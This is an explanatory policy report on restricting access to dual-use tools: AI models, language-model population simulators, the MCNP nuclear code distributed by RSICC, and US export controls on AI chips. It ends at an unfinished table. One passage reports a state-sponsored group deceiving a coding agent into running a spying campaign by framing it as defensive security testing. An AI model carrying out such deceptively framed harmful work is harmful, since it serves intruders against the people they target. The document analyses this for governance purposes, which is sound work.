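# Enforcing restricted access to sensitive AI and simulation tools: the institutions it takes and how enforcement fails

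## What a restricted access regime has to do

A restricted access regime is a set of rules that allows some groups to use a tool and bars others, along with the organisation that applies those rules. Arms export licences work this way, as do the permits laboratories need to keep anthrax. The organisation, or governing body, can be a government agency, a company or a committee. The people it keeps out, or excluded group, may share a nationality, employer, occupation or intention. AI developers adopted the practice around 2020, when OpenAI limited access to its GPT-3 language models to approved users, and governments have since followed.

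The usual reason for restricting a tool is that it works equally well for beneficial and harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who will patch them and the intruder who will exploit them, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said of its own products. The same is true of simulations in which language models play the members of a human population. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) gives two examples. A simulated crowd at a large event shows planners where an evacuation would fail and an attacker where to do the most damage. A simulation of how immigrants respond to policy can help improve housing and health services, or show a hostile government which enforcement operations would drive out the most people. *SocioVerse2* (2026), which presents one such simulation platform, lists misinformation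 campaigns and discriminatory policy among the platform's possible misuses.

Restricting access to prevent misuse also blocks good uses, which Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse-use tradeoff in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. They think restriction is most justified when the possible harm is severe, when other remedies do little by themselves, and when the governing body can target the restriction narrowly. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on AI for cyber security, points out that attackers may steal a model, build their own, or use a substitute outside the regime with much the same ability. When they do, keeping every defender out leaves the defenders worse off. The paper proposes "differential access", which gives selected defenders more access than the public and admits fewer of them as the model becomes more dangerous.

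### Structured and managed access

Shevlane (2022) first named the idea in AI, in *Structured Access*. Developers had mostly debated what to publish and what to keep secret. Shevlane observed that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use remotely without holding the file. A developer who keeps the file and offers remote use can impose two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits or building a version without them. For example, a developer worried about medical diagnosis can vet users and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool, instead of removing medicine from the training data.

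*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) uses "managed access" for much the same arrangement, in which only validated users get tools that add to biosecurity risk.

In the position paper *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) divided access by the part of the model on offer (its code, its training data or its weights, which are the trained parameters), the style of access (querying, inspecting or fine-tuning) and the group that receives it, which need not be the public. An outside auditor, for example, might inspect the weights of a model that everyone else can only query. They argued that access that is too loose can release a dangerous model irreversibly, while access that is too tight can hold back safety research and concentrate power over the technology. They also conceded that there was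 little evidence of how much harm or benefit each style of access adds. A governing body that doesn't know how much more dangerous fine-tuning is than chat access has little basis for deciding how strictly to vet applicants.

### The tasks, from legal authority to appeal

A governing body first needs the authority to refuse access. An agency gets it from a statute, and a company gets it from owning the tool and from the terms its customers accept. The body must then judge which tools are dangerous in whose hands, and use that judgement to draw up a list of controlled tools and written criteria for admission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would leave deliberately limited models open to anonymous users, require registration for stronger ones, and reserve frontier models for vetted organisations and purposes. The 2024 *Recommendations* from NTIA, a US Commerce Department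 agency, named the Export Administration Act as one possible legal basis for restricting models and a new act of Congress as another. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time. It also admitted that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

The next step is identification, which uses a name, an email address and perhaps a passport to link an account to a known person or organisation. For low-risk tools, Carter and Butchello would accept an automated check of an email address or phone number, plus some sign of an institutional affiliation. At higher levels, they suggest a video call or government identification.

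Vetting means finding out who an identified applicant is, whom they work for and what they want the tool for. It ends in approval, refusal or referral to someone more senior. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) sets out a scheme modelled on the customer checks banks run against money laundering. In this scheme, a researcher applies through a university or company, which confirms the person's role and vouches for the project. The host of the model decides which institutions to trust and refuses anyone on a government list, such as the US Treasury's sanctions list. An institution can sponsor an independent researcher and is then responsible for them.

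Delivery gives approved users working access, ideally in a form the governing body can withdraw. Monitoring then checks records of use and raises alerts. Several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed said that even a count of queries per user can reveal unusual activity. The monitor can also compare use with the user's declared purpose. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, a vaccine researcher who generates sequences resembling influenza proteins triggers an alert, and a reviewer allows the work to continue. A user who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes would face closer scrutiny for generating the same sequences.

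Investigators examine the alert and reach a finding. Feldman and colleagues propose freezing suspicious outputs in the meantime but requiring human review before anyone loses access. A company has only its own logs and whatever the customer chooses to explain, which may be enough to spot a strange pattern but not to prove who was behind it. An agency with legal powers can demand documents from employers, banks and shippers.

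Punishment follows a finding of guilt and has to be severe enough to deter. Companies can usually only revoke access. Feldman and colleagues try to strengthen this penalty in two ways. An institution that keeps vouching for problem users can lose access for its whole staff, and platforms share exclusion lists so that a banned user cannot move to a competitor. States can also impose fines and prison sentences.

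Hearing appeals, the last task, matters more when platforms share lists, because one platform's mistake spreads to the others. Whoever hears an appeal considers the complaint and the record of the original decision, then confirms or corrects the decision. Luo and colleagues call for recourse for a different group, the people a simulation portrays. They want the official record to name who made each consequential choice, and they want a formal way to contest the simulation and its use. A refused applicant needs at least as much, because it is hard to appeal a decision without knowing the reasons for it or who made it.

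### Four grounds for keeping someone out

How hard all this is depends heavily on what the rules ask the vetting staff to establish.

Nationality is the easiest criterion to check because states issue documents that prove it and it seldom changes, although dual citizenship complicates things a little. A bigger problem is that online services usually have no reason to ask users their nationality. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that when the US government required licences in June 2026 before Anthropic could provide two models to any foreign person, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones and switched the models off for everyone.

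Verifying affiliation takes more work. An employer can confirm that someone is on the staff, but people change jobs, hold two posts at once or work for a subsidiary whose real owner is several companies up the ownership chain. Banks face this problem too. A-Team Insight reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in a review of how firms screen for sanctioned parties, gave examples of evasion through complex ownership chains and third parties.

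Often no employer or registry can conclusively confirm a person's occupation. Doctors and pilots hold licences, but a vetting officer has to infer whether someone is a "security researcher" or "member of the scientific community" from publications, conference appearances or a plausible explanation. Carter and Butchello warn that such signs favour people at rich, established institutions over newcomers and researchers in poorer countries. These disadvantaged groups are therefore more likely to face wrongful exclusion, which means being kept out when the rules allow them access.

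Purpose is harder still to verify because it concerns the future. An applicant can lie about it, or tell the truth and change plans later. Grant documents and a call to a colleague can show that a project exists, but not that the applicant will use the tool only for that project. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a Chinese state-sponsored group that ran a spying campaign through Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 deceived the model into treating the work as defensive security testing. A trained officer might have asked better questions, but honest applicants give the same explanation every day.

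The grounds for access that are easy to check are poor guides to danger. Nationality barely indicates what someone will do with a protein design tool. Their purpose is closer to what the regime is meant to control, but it is harder to check. Feldman and colleagues settle for fixed lists in the clear cases and institutional judgement in the rest.

### Hosted tools, copies and physical objects

A hosted tool stays on the provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, while a copied tool runs on the user's own machine. Chips, laboratory equipment and pathogen samples are physical objects.

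| | Hosted tool | Copy | Physical object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the governing body see how people use it? | Yes, query by query | Rarely | Only by inspection |
| Can it take the tool back? | Yes, within minutes | No, though an expiring licence key may help | Yes, if inspectors can find it |
| How does it reach excluded people? | Shared accounts, resold access, imitation models | Duplication at almost no cost | Resale, theft, smuggling |

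The bottom row covers leakage, in which excluded people use the tool after it has left the approved user's control or through an intermediary. Hosting reduces leakage but does not end it. Shevlane notes that a user can train a new model on a hosted model's answers, and that a cap on queries makes this harder. Hosting also costs money for computing and staff, which a small academic laboratory may not have. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists hesitate to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will bring funding cuts or intimidation.

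When a developer gives out copies of a model, control depends almost entirely on the decision about who gets one, because a technically able recipient can remove built-in safeguards and pass the files on. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), some version will probably stay in circulation for good. Shevlane describes partial defences, such as encrypting the weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key, but considers them less secure than hosting. For the highest-risk tools, Carter and Butchello set stricter rules for copies than for hosted access. A user who wants the full model must have a specific project that requires it, and the developer checks the plans. A user who will only query the hosted version needs a verified identity and a good reason.

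Physical objects spread more slowly than software. One chip serves one owner at a time, and customs officers can count a shipment. Living pathogens are an exception, since anyone with a sample and some skill can grow more. Sellers can also check each order. When an order resembles a dangerous pathogen, companies that make DNA on request often ask for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and for a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello ask less of users of even the riskiest software, which produces only a design that someone still has to make.

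### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a tool and the rules bar 100 of them. The governing body's check flags 95% of the barred applicants and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900.

- Correct flags: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False flags: 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998
- Wrongful admissions (barred people who get in): 100 − 95 = 5

Staff therefore have 2,093 flags to review, and fewer than one in twenty points to a barred person. If they skip the review and refuse everyone flagged, they turn away 21 legitimate applicants for each barred one. Reviewing every flag at half a day each takes about 1,050 working days, or roughly five people for a year. It is also hard for reviewers to stay attentive, because someone who cleared every flag without reading it would be right 95% of the time. If tired reviewers clear one in ten of the barred people flagged, wrongful admissions rise from 5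 to about 14, and most of the people wrongly admitted will have been flagged first.

The imbalance arises mainly because barred applicants are rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reports the same calculation for lie detector tests of US security staff, also assuming one serious threat per 1,000 people. If a test more accurate than the polygraph is likely to be in practice were set to catch 80% of the threats, about 200 innocent people would come under suspicion for each threat caught. The ratio of false to correct flags was about 1,000 times higher than when half the people tested were threats. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better test.

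A 95% catch rate may be generous, because people with something to hide adapt. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) reports that some firms could not easily detect disguised or variant names, including names with non-Latin characters. It also lists the handling of alerts as a common cause of suspected breaches. AML Analytics (2026), a vendor of screening tests, reports that 44% to 47% of firms resolved alerts within a working day, while more than a quarter needed three to five days to close alerts about names. For a software engineer dealing with a cyber attack, that delay amounts to wrongful exclusion.

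Most flags are wrong mainly because barred applicants are rare, so the best remedy may be to run the check on a smaller group in which they are more common. Suppose a simple first filter, such as an employer's word, clears 95,000 applicants and leaves 5,000, including 90 of the 100 barred. If the check works as well on this smaller group, it produces about 86 correct flags and 98 false ones, so reviewers have fewer than 200 cases instead of 2,093. But the filter has already cleared ten barred people and the check misses four or five more, so wrongful admissions roughly triple.

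## Simulation software: nuclear codes and simulators of human populations

Since 1962, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has housed the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC), which operates the longest-running restricted access regime for simulation tools. The centre collects nuclear software and distributes it to people whom US law allows to have it. Its most popular program is MCNP, which Los Alamos National Laboratory develops and only RSICC distributes, according to the centre's overview, *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024). An MCNP user describes an object, such as a concrete wall or a cask of spent fuel, and the program sends simulated particles through it one at a time, choosing each collision at random. The averages over many particles show how much radiation gets through the wall, or whether the fuel could sustain a chain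 reaction.

Hospitals and reactor designers need the calculations that the nuclear code MCNP performs, and a bomb maker might too. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted in FedScoop's *Cloud server an avenue for foreign nationals to use certain U.S. nuclear codes*, said that MCNP is not a complete weapon design tool but can do calculations that would help design a weapon. He was worried that it could help someone design the core of an improvised nuclear device. Sara Pozzi, who teaches nuclear engineering at the University of Michigan, told the same reporter she wasn't sure why anyone saw a risk, though she acknowledged that the code could in principle give the mass and shape of a critical assembly.

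### How the law sorts applicants

The Departments of Commerce, Energy, State and the Treasury all have rules that apply to RSICC's software, according to the centre's director (Valentine, 2024, *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*). MCNP is covered by the Energy Department's 10 CFR Part 810, which is based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and governs help to foreign nuclear programmes. Part 810 applies to transfers of technology inside the United States as well as abroad (OMB.report). Giving a copy to a foreign student in Michigan can therefore count as a "deemed export".

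Appendix A of the regulation lists approved countries. The Secretary of Energy has issued a general authorization for these countries, which means that nobody has to request permission case by case, according to the definition CustomsMobile reproduces. The authorization excludes sensitive technology such as uranium enrichment. Sending MCNP to any other country, or to its citizens, requires a specific authorization. The list changes with foreign policy, even when the software and its users stay the same. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* records that the Secretary approved the Philippines and Singapore in September 2025, so Singaporean engineers now come under the general authorization.

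Customers can also have trouble finding out which programs the rules cover. RSICC (2026) dates the department's decision to control SCALE, Oak Ridge's own suite for nuclear safety analysis, to February 2023. But in December 2024 Valentine said the decision was still under consideration and a formal letter was expected shortly. Anyone who asked for SCALE between those dates may not have known whether Part 810 applied.

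### One request from registration to delivery

Suppose a doctoral student at a US university wants to use MCNP to design the shielding around a medical accelerator. The student first registers with RSICC, giving an employer or university, funding sources and every citizenship held, and creates a PIN that later serves as a signature. RSICC requires an institutional email address and rejects those from services such as Gmail. Its instructions don't mention a passport check to confirm the declared citizenships, so RSICC seems to rely heavily on the university having checked who its students are.

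The student then picks a package, accepts a software licence and an export control agreement, and writes a statement of the intended use. RSICC rejects statements that mention only research, training or education. It requires the type of calculation and the application and, for reactor work, the type of reactor and whether it is for commercial, maritime or space use. An earlier set of slides, also titled *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (Valentine, 2023), gives a model answer: criticality safety calculations for storing and transporting commercial reactor fuel. The student might write that they will use MCNP to estimate the dose behind the concrete walls of a treatment room.

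Citizenship now determines which reviews the request needs. US citizens have the simplest route. An applicant with even one citizenship from outside Appendix A needs approval from the Energy Department's nonproliferation office. By policy, that office reviews such applicants for every code RSICC distributes, including those Part 810 does not cover. The 2016 version of RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement* excludes all companies and citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

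RSICC also screens the student's university against the government's lists of denied parties and reviews the intended use. It does this even for Americans working in the United States, because the law restricts some uses for them as well. Military and space work needs US government sponsorship, and helping foreigners with enrichment, heavy water production or the reprocessing of spent fuel needs the Energy Secretary's specific approval. These concrete activities are easier for a reviewer to assess than whether somebody is a "legitimate researcher", but an applicant planning a restricted use can still lie and describe a treatment room instead.

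It is hard to establish how long the reviews take. One clue is that people without US citizenship must register 80 days ahead for the MCNP classes at Los Alamos listed by RSICC (2025). LANL's *MCNP® Online Class Registration* (2021) explains part of the reason. Staff check applicants against denial lists and send some applications for export approval to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nonproliferation arm. Commercial exporters wait longer. *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, reports that specific authorizations under Part 810 took 130 days on average in the 1990s and later almost 400. Those cases involve whole deals, so a single software request probably moves faster.

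After approval, the student downloads the program or receives it by post. Postal delivery to customers abroad takes up to eight weeks and is not tracked.

RSICC's *SINGLE-USER SOFTWARE LICENSE for MCNP® Software Code* allows the student to use MCNP only for the stated purpose and only while at that university. RSICC made this explicit in February 2015, after finding that people had been approved for one job or project and then moved to another. A graduate who joins a hospital must apply again. Departing users are supposed to either return the discs or break them and send photographs showing the package name. The photographs don't show whether a user has kept a downloaded file or the backup copy that the licence allows.

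Shared computers need their own rules because the technicians who maintain them can open the files. RSICC requires every system administrator who could reach the program to hold a licence for the exact version installed. Administrators must check each user's licence and current employer before opening an account, and one of them must send RSICC a list of users every November. RSICC charges administrators nothing for their own licences. Much of the monitoring therefore falls to technicians at universities and companies, whom RSICC doesn't pay.

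### Volumes, fees and a rough annual cost

According to Valentine, RSICC distributed 5,027 packages in fiscal 2024, 1,530 of them to universities. That is about 20 per working day, few enough for someone to read every statement of use, so RSICC doesn't need the automatic flagging that swamps reviewers when there are hundreds of thousands of applicants. RSICC has over 15,000 active customers in more than 100 countries and has sent out over 28,000 copies of MCNP since 2010. Most of its customers are in the United States. Valentine's list of 23 countries, which covers roughly a decade, shows 44,381 packages going to the United States and 146 to China.

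Since November 2025, RSICC has charged $940 for an ordinary request, $1,182 for one that needs extended export control and nonproliferation reviews, and $1,750 for access only through a secure server at Oak Ridge. It describes the fee as recovering its costs for the archive, customer support and the background checks that the government requires. Multiplying the two main fees by the 2024 volume gives a rough annual cost:

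- If every request were ordinary: 5,027 × $940 = about $4.7 million
- If every request needed the extended review: 5,027 × $1,182 = about $5.9 million

RSICC collects less than that because it waives the fee for nuclear engineering departments at US universities and for researchers supported by its government sponsors. If no university paid, the same calculation would give $3.3 million to $4.1 million, and the other waivers would reduce it further. But waived requests still take staff time, so the range before waivers is the better guess at what the work costs. Applying 2025 fees to 2024 volumes makes little difference, since the two main fees were $950 and $1,188 in fiscal 2021 to 2023.

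A larger problem is that the fee pays for much besides restricting access. RSICC tests and packages software, maintains old versions and publishes a newsletter, and it would do most of this even if anyone could download MCNP. The $242 gap between the two main fees may be a better estimate of what it costs to vet one applicant more closely. It is still incomplete, because the ordinary fee already includes basic screening, and RSICC doesn't say whether the higher fee covers the time of the federal officials who decide. Restricting access probably costs RSICC itself well under $5 million a year. Nobody seems to have added up the costs to the NNSA, the system administrators and the investigators.

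### The secure server

Until the mid-2010s, citizens of countries such as Russia, India and China normally couldn't get MCNP, even when they worked on projects the US government supported. Partners in ITER, the international fusion experiment, had to send their input files to Oak Ridge, where someone ran the program for them. If a file contained a mistake, they had to correct it and send it again.

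RSICC obtained funding in 2014 for a server that lets such people run the code without holding a copy. Valentine explained its design to FedScoop. The server has no connection to the laboratory's other computers. It accepts only plain text files and blocks users who try to upload anything else. It holds only compiled versions of the programs, altered so that stolen copies won't run on another machine. RSICC keeps a copy of every user's input and output. About a year after opening, the server had 80 users, including two Russians who were estimating radiation doses to people living near Chernobyl.

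Lyman doubted that the demand justified the change. He thought letting graduate students "fiddle around with advanced reactor design" was a poor reason to spread a sensitive code, and he wanted the government to name applications where access would make a dramatic difference to health or safety. Valentine replied that few people would attempt anything illicit on a system where staff can easily review all they do. That is reasonable, but the deterrent depends on someone reading the files. If a file contains a calculation on an unusual lump of fissile material, the reviewer must also be able to tell a safety benchmark from a weapon. Such review may be feasible with 80 users.

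One strength of the arrangement is that RSICC most closely monitors the users it trusts least, and bars them from running the code on any other server. It can see little of what customers who hold copies do with them, as is usual with copied software.

### Whether the regime keeps anyone out

Federal investigators have used RSICC's licensing records in several inquiries into its customers. Valentine names the Energy Department's Inspector General, the FBI and the US Attorney General's Office, but gives no cases or outcomes. The records would be useful because they show who held which version, at which employer and for what declared purpose, so an investigator can compare the declared purpose with what the person did. They don't reveal a leak by themselves, so they help only after something else has raised suspicion.

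RSICC offers only its own assurance that its software has not leaked. Valentine wrote in 2023 that the centre had distributed over 150,000 packages "without issue", which is hard to reconcile with several federal investigations of its customers unless "issue" means a fault on RSICC's side. RSICC's public documents describe no copy of MCNP reaching a barred user, but the centre cannot see how its copies are used, so it would rarely find out. An outsider could look for leaks more directly by checking papers from barred countries that report MCNP calculations against RSICC's records, since scientists usually name the code behind a published result.

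The public figures also omit refusals. Valentine reports how many packages RSICC sent but not how many requests it turned down, so there is no count of wrongful admissions or wrongful exclusions. Pozzi's experience suggests that some exclusions are wrongful or at least pointless. Foreign students in her radiation shielding class had trouble getting MCNP, and some used Geant4 instead, an open-source toolkit that anyone can download. She told FedScoop that Geant4 often gave similar results but took much longer to run.

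Besides Geant4, substitutes for MCNP include OpenMC, an open-source code that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and handles many of the same reactor calculations. Valentine said that the Russians also have codes similar to MCNP. He argued that MCNP can compute more and that experimenters have tested it more thoroughly than most rivals, which lets engineers design with smaller safety margins.

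A person denied access to MCNP can still do the calculation, but more slowly and with less reason to trust the answer. A state weapons programme can write and test its own code. A small group working on a crude device would miss MCNP's validation more, but its main obstacle is getting fissile material, which other laws protect. The case for controlling MCNP is therefore fairly modest. For a few million dollars a year, the controls add a delay and a paper trail where other barriers already limit the danger. The same kind of control would have to do much more if a tool were all its users needed to cause harm.

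### Simulators of human populations

Researchers who simulate societies have mostly wanted their tools to spread. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design*, proposed a "Living Earth Simulator" to model the whole globe, including its people and economies. They wanted simulation tools "accessible for everyone" and a shared library of interchangeable parts, and cited Linux and Wikipedia as examples of how to organise it. They listed Los Alamos and Oak Ridge among the centres already turning to social simulation; Los Alamos staff had simulated traffic across Dallas and Portland.

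Language models have since made the work much easier. Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, connected an open-source program for running groups of agents to GPT-4o mini, a cheap commercial model from OpenAI. A text file described the places and the people, each with a biography and a plan. Anyone with a little programming skill could obtain all of this. In one trial, a simulated teacher tried out rules for late homework. When the rules were strict and the assignments hard, the researchers could get the simulated students to cheat, but only after giving them a private room to talk in. When the researchers reran laboratory experiments on cooperation, the agents' behavior changed in the same direction as that of human subjects, but often more strongly.

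No one runs an RSICC for such simulators. The fullest proposal for limits comes from Luo and colleagues. With their two scenarios in mind, the crowd at a large event and the immigrant population, they set three preconditions for using simulations in policy:

1. Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Historical records often reflect discriminatory policy, so developers should also test the model against what members of the group report about their own lives. Where they can't, they should leave the group out and say so prominently in the policy record.
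2. Nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Its members should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model, and they should later see the results in plain language.
3. Nobody should simulate without accountability. Besides recording who made each choice and giving people a way to contest it, this means that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

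They also ask developers to publish reports on how they built and tested each simulator and who should interpret it, and to update these reports as people use it.

These preconditions limit what officials may do with a simulation's results, but not who may run one. Luo and colleagues say they want boundaries on use in consequential decisions, not on the technology itself. The preconditions would therefore do almost nothing to prevent the crowd scenario, because someone planning an attack doesn't file a policy record. They would help more in the immigration scenario. If officials had to record why they chose an enforcement plan, people harmed by it could challenge the decision under anti-discrimination laws, which require a traceable choice by an identifiable person. But a government bent on deportation would first have to agree to keep those records.

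Luo and colleagues think voluntary rules could work for now, because governments are adopting these simulators slowly and only a small community builds them. This may be true for researchers who attend the same workshops, but it gives little reason to expect that people who only download the code would follow the rules.

*SocioVerse2*, a platform built mainly at Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, comes closer to a working control system. It assigns each data source to a usage tier. Researchers can use unrestricted sources freely. Sources with restricted or unclear terms are for research and demonstration, and any commercial run that uses them must be confirmed for that study. The service that supplies simulated people exposes demographic tags and statistical profiles but no raw social media posts. The platform also logs every change the researcher makes to the study and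 every call to a language model, including the prompt and the answer. It pauses for a human decision at set points, such as before creating a study or spending money on a run.

This is good scientific practice and would help an honest team reconstruct what it did, but it is a weak barrier to misuse. The tiers depend on the data's licence terms, not on who the user is. The person who approves each step is also the one who wants the result. The logs go into the study's own workspace, so a misuser who installs the open-source package would hold the evidence against himself and could delete it. On Oak Ridge's secure server, by contrast, RSICC keeps the copies.

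### Why the nuclear method transfers badly

RSICC can refuse people access to MCNP because it is the only source of the code, whereas population simulators have no single distributor. *SocioVerse2* compares twelve platforms and marks at least nine, including itself, as open source. Its developers work largely in China, where a US licensing office could not easily enforce restrictions. The closest equivalent to a single distributor is the company that hosts the language model. One simulation of 19,235 residents over 15 steps needed about 275,000 model calls, which a host could notice if it knew what to look for, but a user who expected scrutiny could run an open-weight model instead.

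The list of controlled tools would also be hard to write. Physicists can check MCNP's accuracy against measurements, but a population simulator is dangerous to the extent that it predicts what people will do, and nobody can measure this for the most worrying uses. Scores do exist for some harmless tasks. In *SocioVerse2*, 300 simulated firms correctly predicted the direction of the monthly change in a US manufacturing index 58.6% of the time over 32 months, against 51.7% for market forecasters. No comparable score exists for predictions of how a crowd would react to an attack that never happened, or a neighbourhood to a raid. Luo and colleagues make the same point about validation in general. A governing body could therefore restrict a simulator that has no predictive value and leave a better one unrestricted.

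Statements of use would also help less with population simulators than with nuclear codes. Nuclear law can single out enrichment and reprocessing because they are recognisable industrial activities with few innocent versions. A planner and an attacker could both truthfully say they wanted a simulator to show where a crowd would get stuck.

A government uses the nuclear regime to control everyone else, and the rules allow for its own use. RSICC's agreement, for example, forbids military uses unless the US government authorises and sponsors them. The hardest difference is that in the immigration scenario, the dangerous user may be a government acting within its own laws. An agency that licensed simulators would answer to the same leaders it was supposed to refuse, and a ministry planning deportations would describe its purpose as ordinary administration. Courts or a legislature might restrain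 such a government, but a licensing office inside the executive probably could not.

RSICC's secure server seems easier to adapt to population simulators than its licences, because someone controls some of the data these simulators use. *SocioVerse2* draws on about 10.1 million profiles of real users of X and the Chinese network RedNote. A host could hold such records, run simulations for approved users and keep copies of their requests, much as RSICC does for people who aren't allowed their own copy of MCNP. Private misusers would then have to rely on synthetic personas that anyone can download, which represent real populations less well. A government would lose less, because *SocioVerse2* accepts population files that users supply, and an immigration ministry has its own.

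## AI chips: the US export control bureau

RSICC handles about 20 requests per working day and is the only source of its most popular program. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, handles about 120 export licence applications per working day, for goods it never holds. These goods include the specialised chips, most of them from Nvidia, that companies use to train and run AI models. The US government restricts advanced chips because they could help China develop AI-powered military systems, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's auditing agency.

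The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, resale from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A chip therefore stays under US rules after a foreign buyer takes delivery. But BIS cannot track the chip directly after that and depends on sellers, data centres and foreign police to learn where it goes.

### One sale, from application to inspection

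Suppose a US company wants to sell servers containing 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips to a data centre operator in Malaysia. The company must first check whether it needs a licence, which is permission for a particular export. (The US government used the same instrument on two Anthropic models in June 2026.) Since 19 November 2026, it has needed one unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced this requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), because it considers chips sent there more likely than usual to reach barred buyers. Sales to companies with headquarters in China already required a licence.

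The seller applies online. Engineers and analysts at BIS assess the application, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review it. Any of them can recommend conditions, such as a yearly report on where the chips are. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to interagency committees. BIS has 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, according to a July letter from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

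GAO found that the information relevant to an application is spread across several classified and unclassified systems, and that BIS doesn't give the other departments ready access to all of it. A Defense official could therefore approve the Malaysian sale without seeing something BIS already knows about the buyer.

After delivery, BIS may send an officer to make an end-use check. These checks are meant to test whether foreign buyers are genuine and to identify those who divert goods, according to the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. An officer in Malaysia could visit the data centre and count the servers. That would be good evidence of where they were that day, but the operator could move them the following week. BIS has 25 enforcement officials overseas to cover every kind of good it controls, so most buyers can probably expect few visits or none.

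A January 2025 BIS rule also requires the factories that make and package advanced chips to investigate their customers, and it provides a vetting form and lists of approved chip designers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). This is sensible because there are far fewer factories than resellers, but it does not stop resellers from buying finished servers and lying about the destination.

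### The Entity List

The location of a buyer's headquarters is a crude test, so BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations it considers a threat. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides whom to add. Exporters need a licence to supply the companies added in November 2026 with anything the export regulations cover, and BIS starts from a presumption of refusal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

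A list of names works only if exporters recognise the names. Cadence, a US maker of chip design software, sold to a customer called Central South CAD Center. BIS said Cadence had reason to know that this was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the list. Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025 and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier.

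Ownership creates a wider gap. If a listed company owns 60% of an unlisted one, the restrictions on the owner generally don't apply to the unlisted company's purchases. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any company that listed parties own by 50% or more. Within two months, it suspended the rule as part of trade negotiations with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

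Without an ownership rule, BIS has to keep adding names as barred buyers set up new companies, but its pace has slowed sharply. It added 463 entities in 2022 and 465 in 2023, according to the bureau's annual reports, as cited in the Senate Banking Committee letter. Miller & Chevalier count 143 additions in 2025, the last in October, and none in the first half of 2026. Warren wrote in late July that there had still been none.

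The committee acted again in November 2026, adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the list, including Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not say that any diversion had occurred. This low standard of proof lets BIS act on a suspicion long before a prosecutor could, so a lack of courtroom evidence is a poor reason to leave a suspicious company off the list.

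### Chips for rent

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in Malaysia over the internet. Access to the chip then works more like access to a hosted tool. Customs officers have nothing to intercept, but the data centre operator has a customer account and a record of use.

BIS began to control remote access to AI chips on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters and data centres must also investigate whether someone in those places owns or controls a customer, which is research that banks find difficult.

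The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what an online shopper or social media user sees next. As with other restrictions based on purpose, a customer can lie, because the chips that train a recommender can also train a language model. An operator might be able to tell the two apart by monitoring how the customer uses the machines, but many customers would object to being watched that closely, and the operator earns money by keeping them. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider penalties such as import restrictions, which gives governments a reason to prevent evasion even if operators do not try to.

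### Money and posts

GAO reports that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Much of that growth had little to do with AI chips. About 60% of the new money came in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and the bureau spent it mainly on controls against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and on a new office that examines foreign technology in US supply chains.

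The increases since then have gone mostly to enforcement. The table's 2024 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security budget request. The totals for 2026 and 2027 come from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026), and the enforcement figures for those years come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the bureau head's testimony to Congress.

| Fiscal year | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
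|---|---|---|---|
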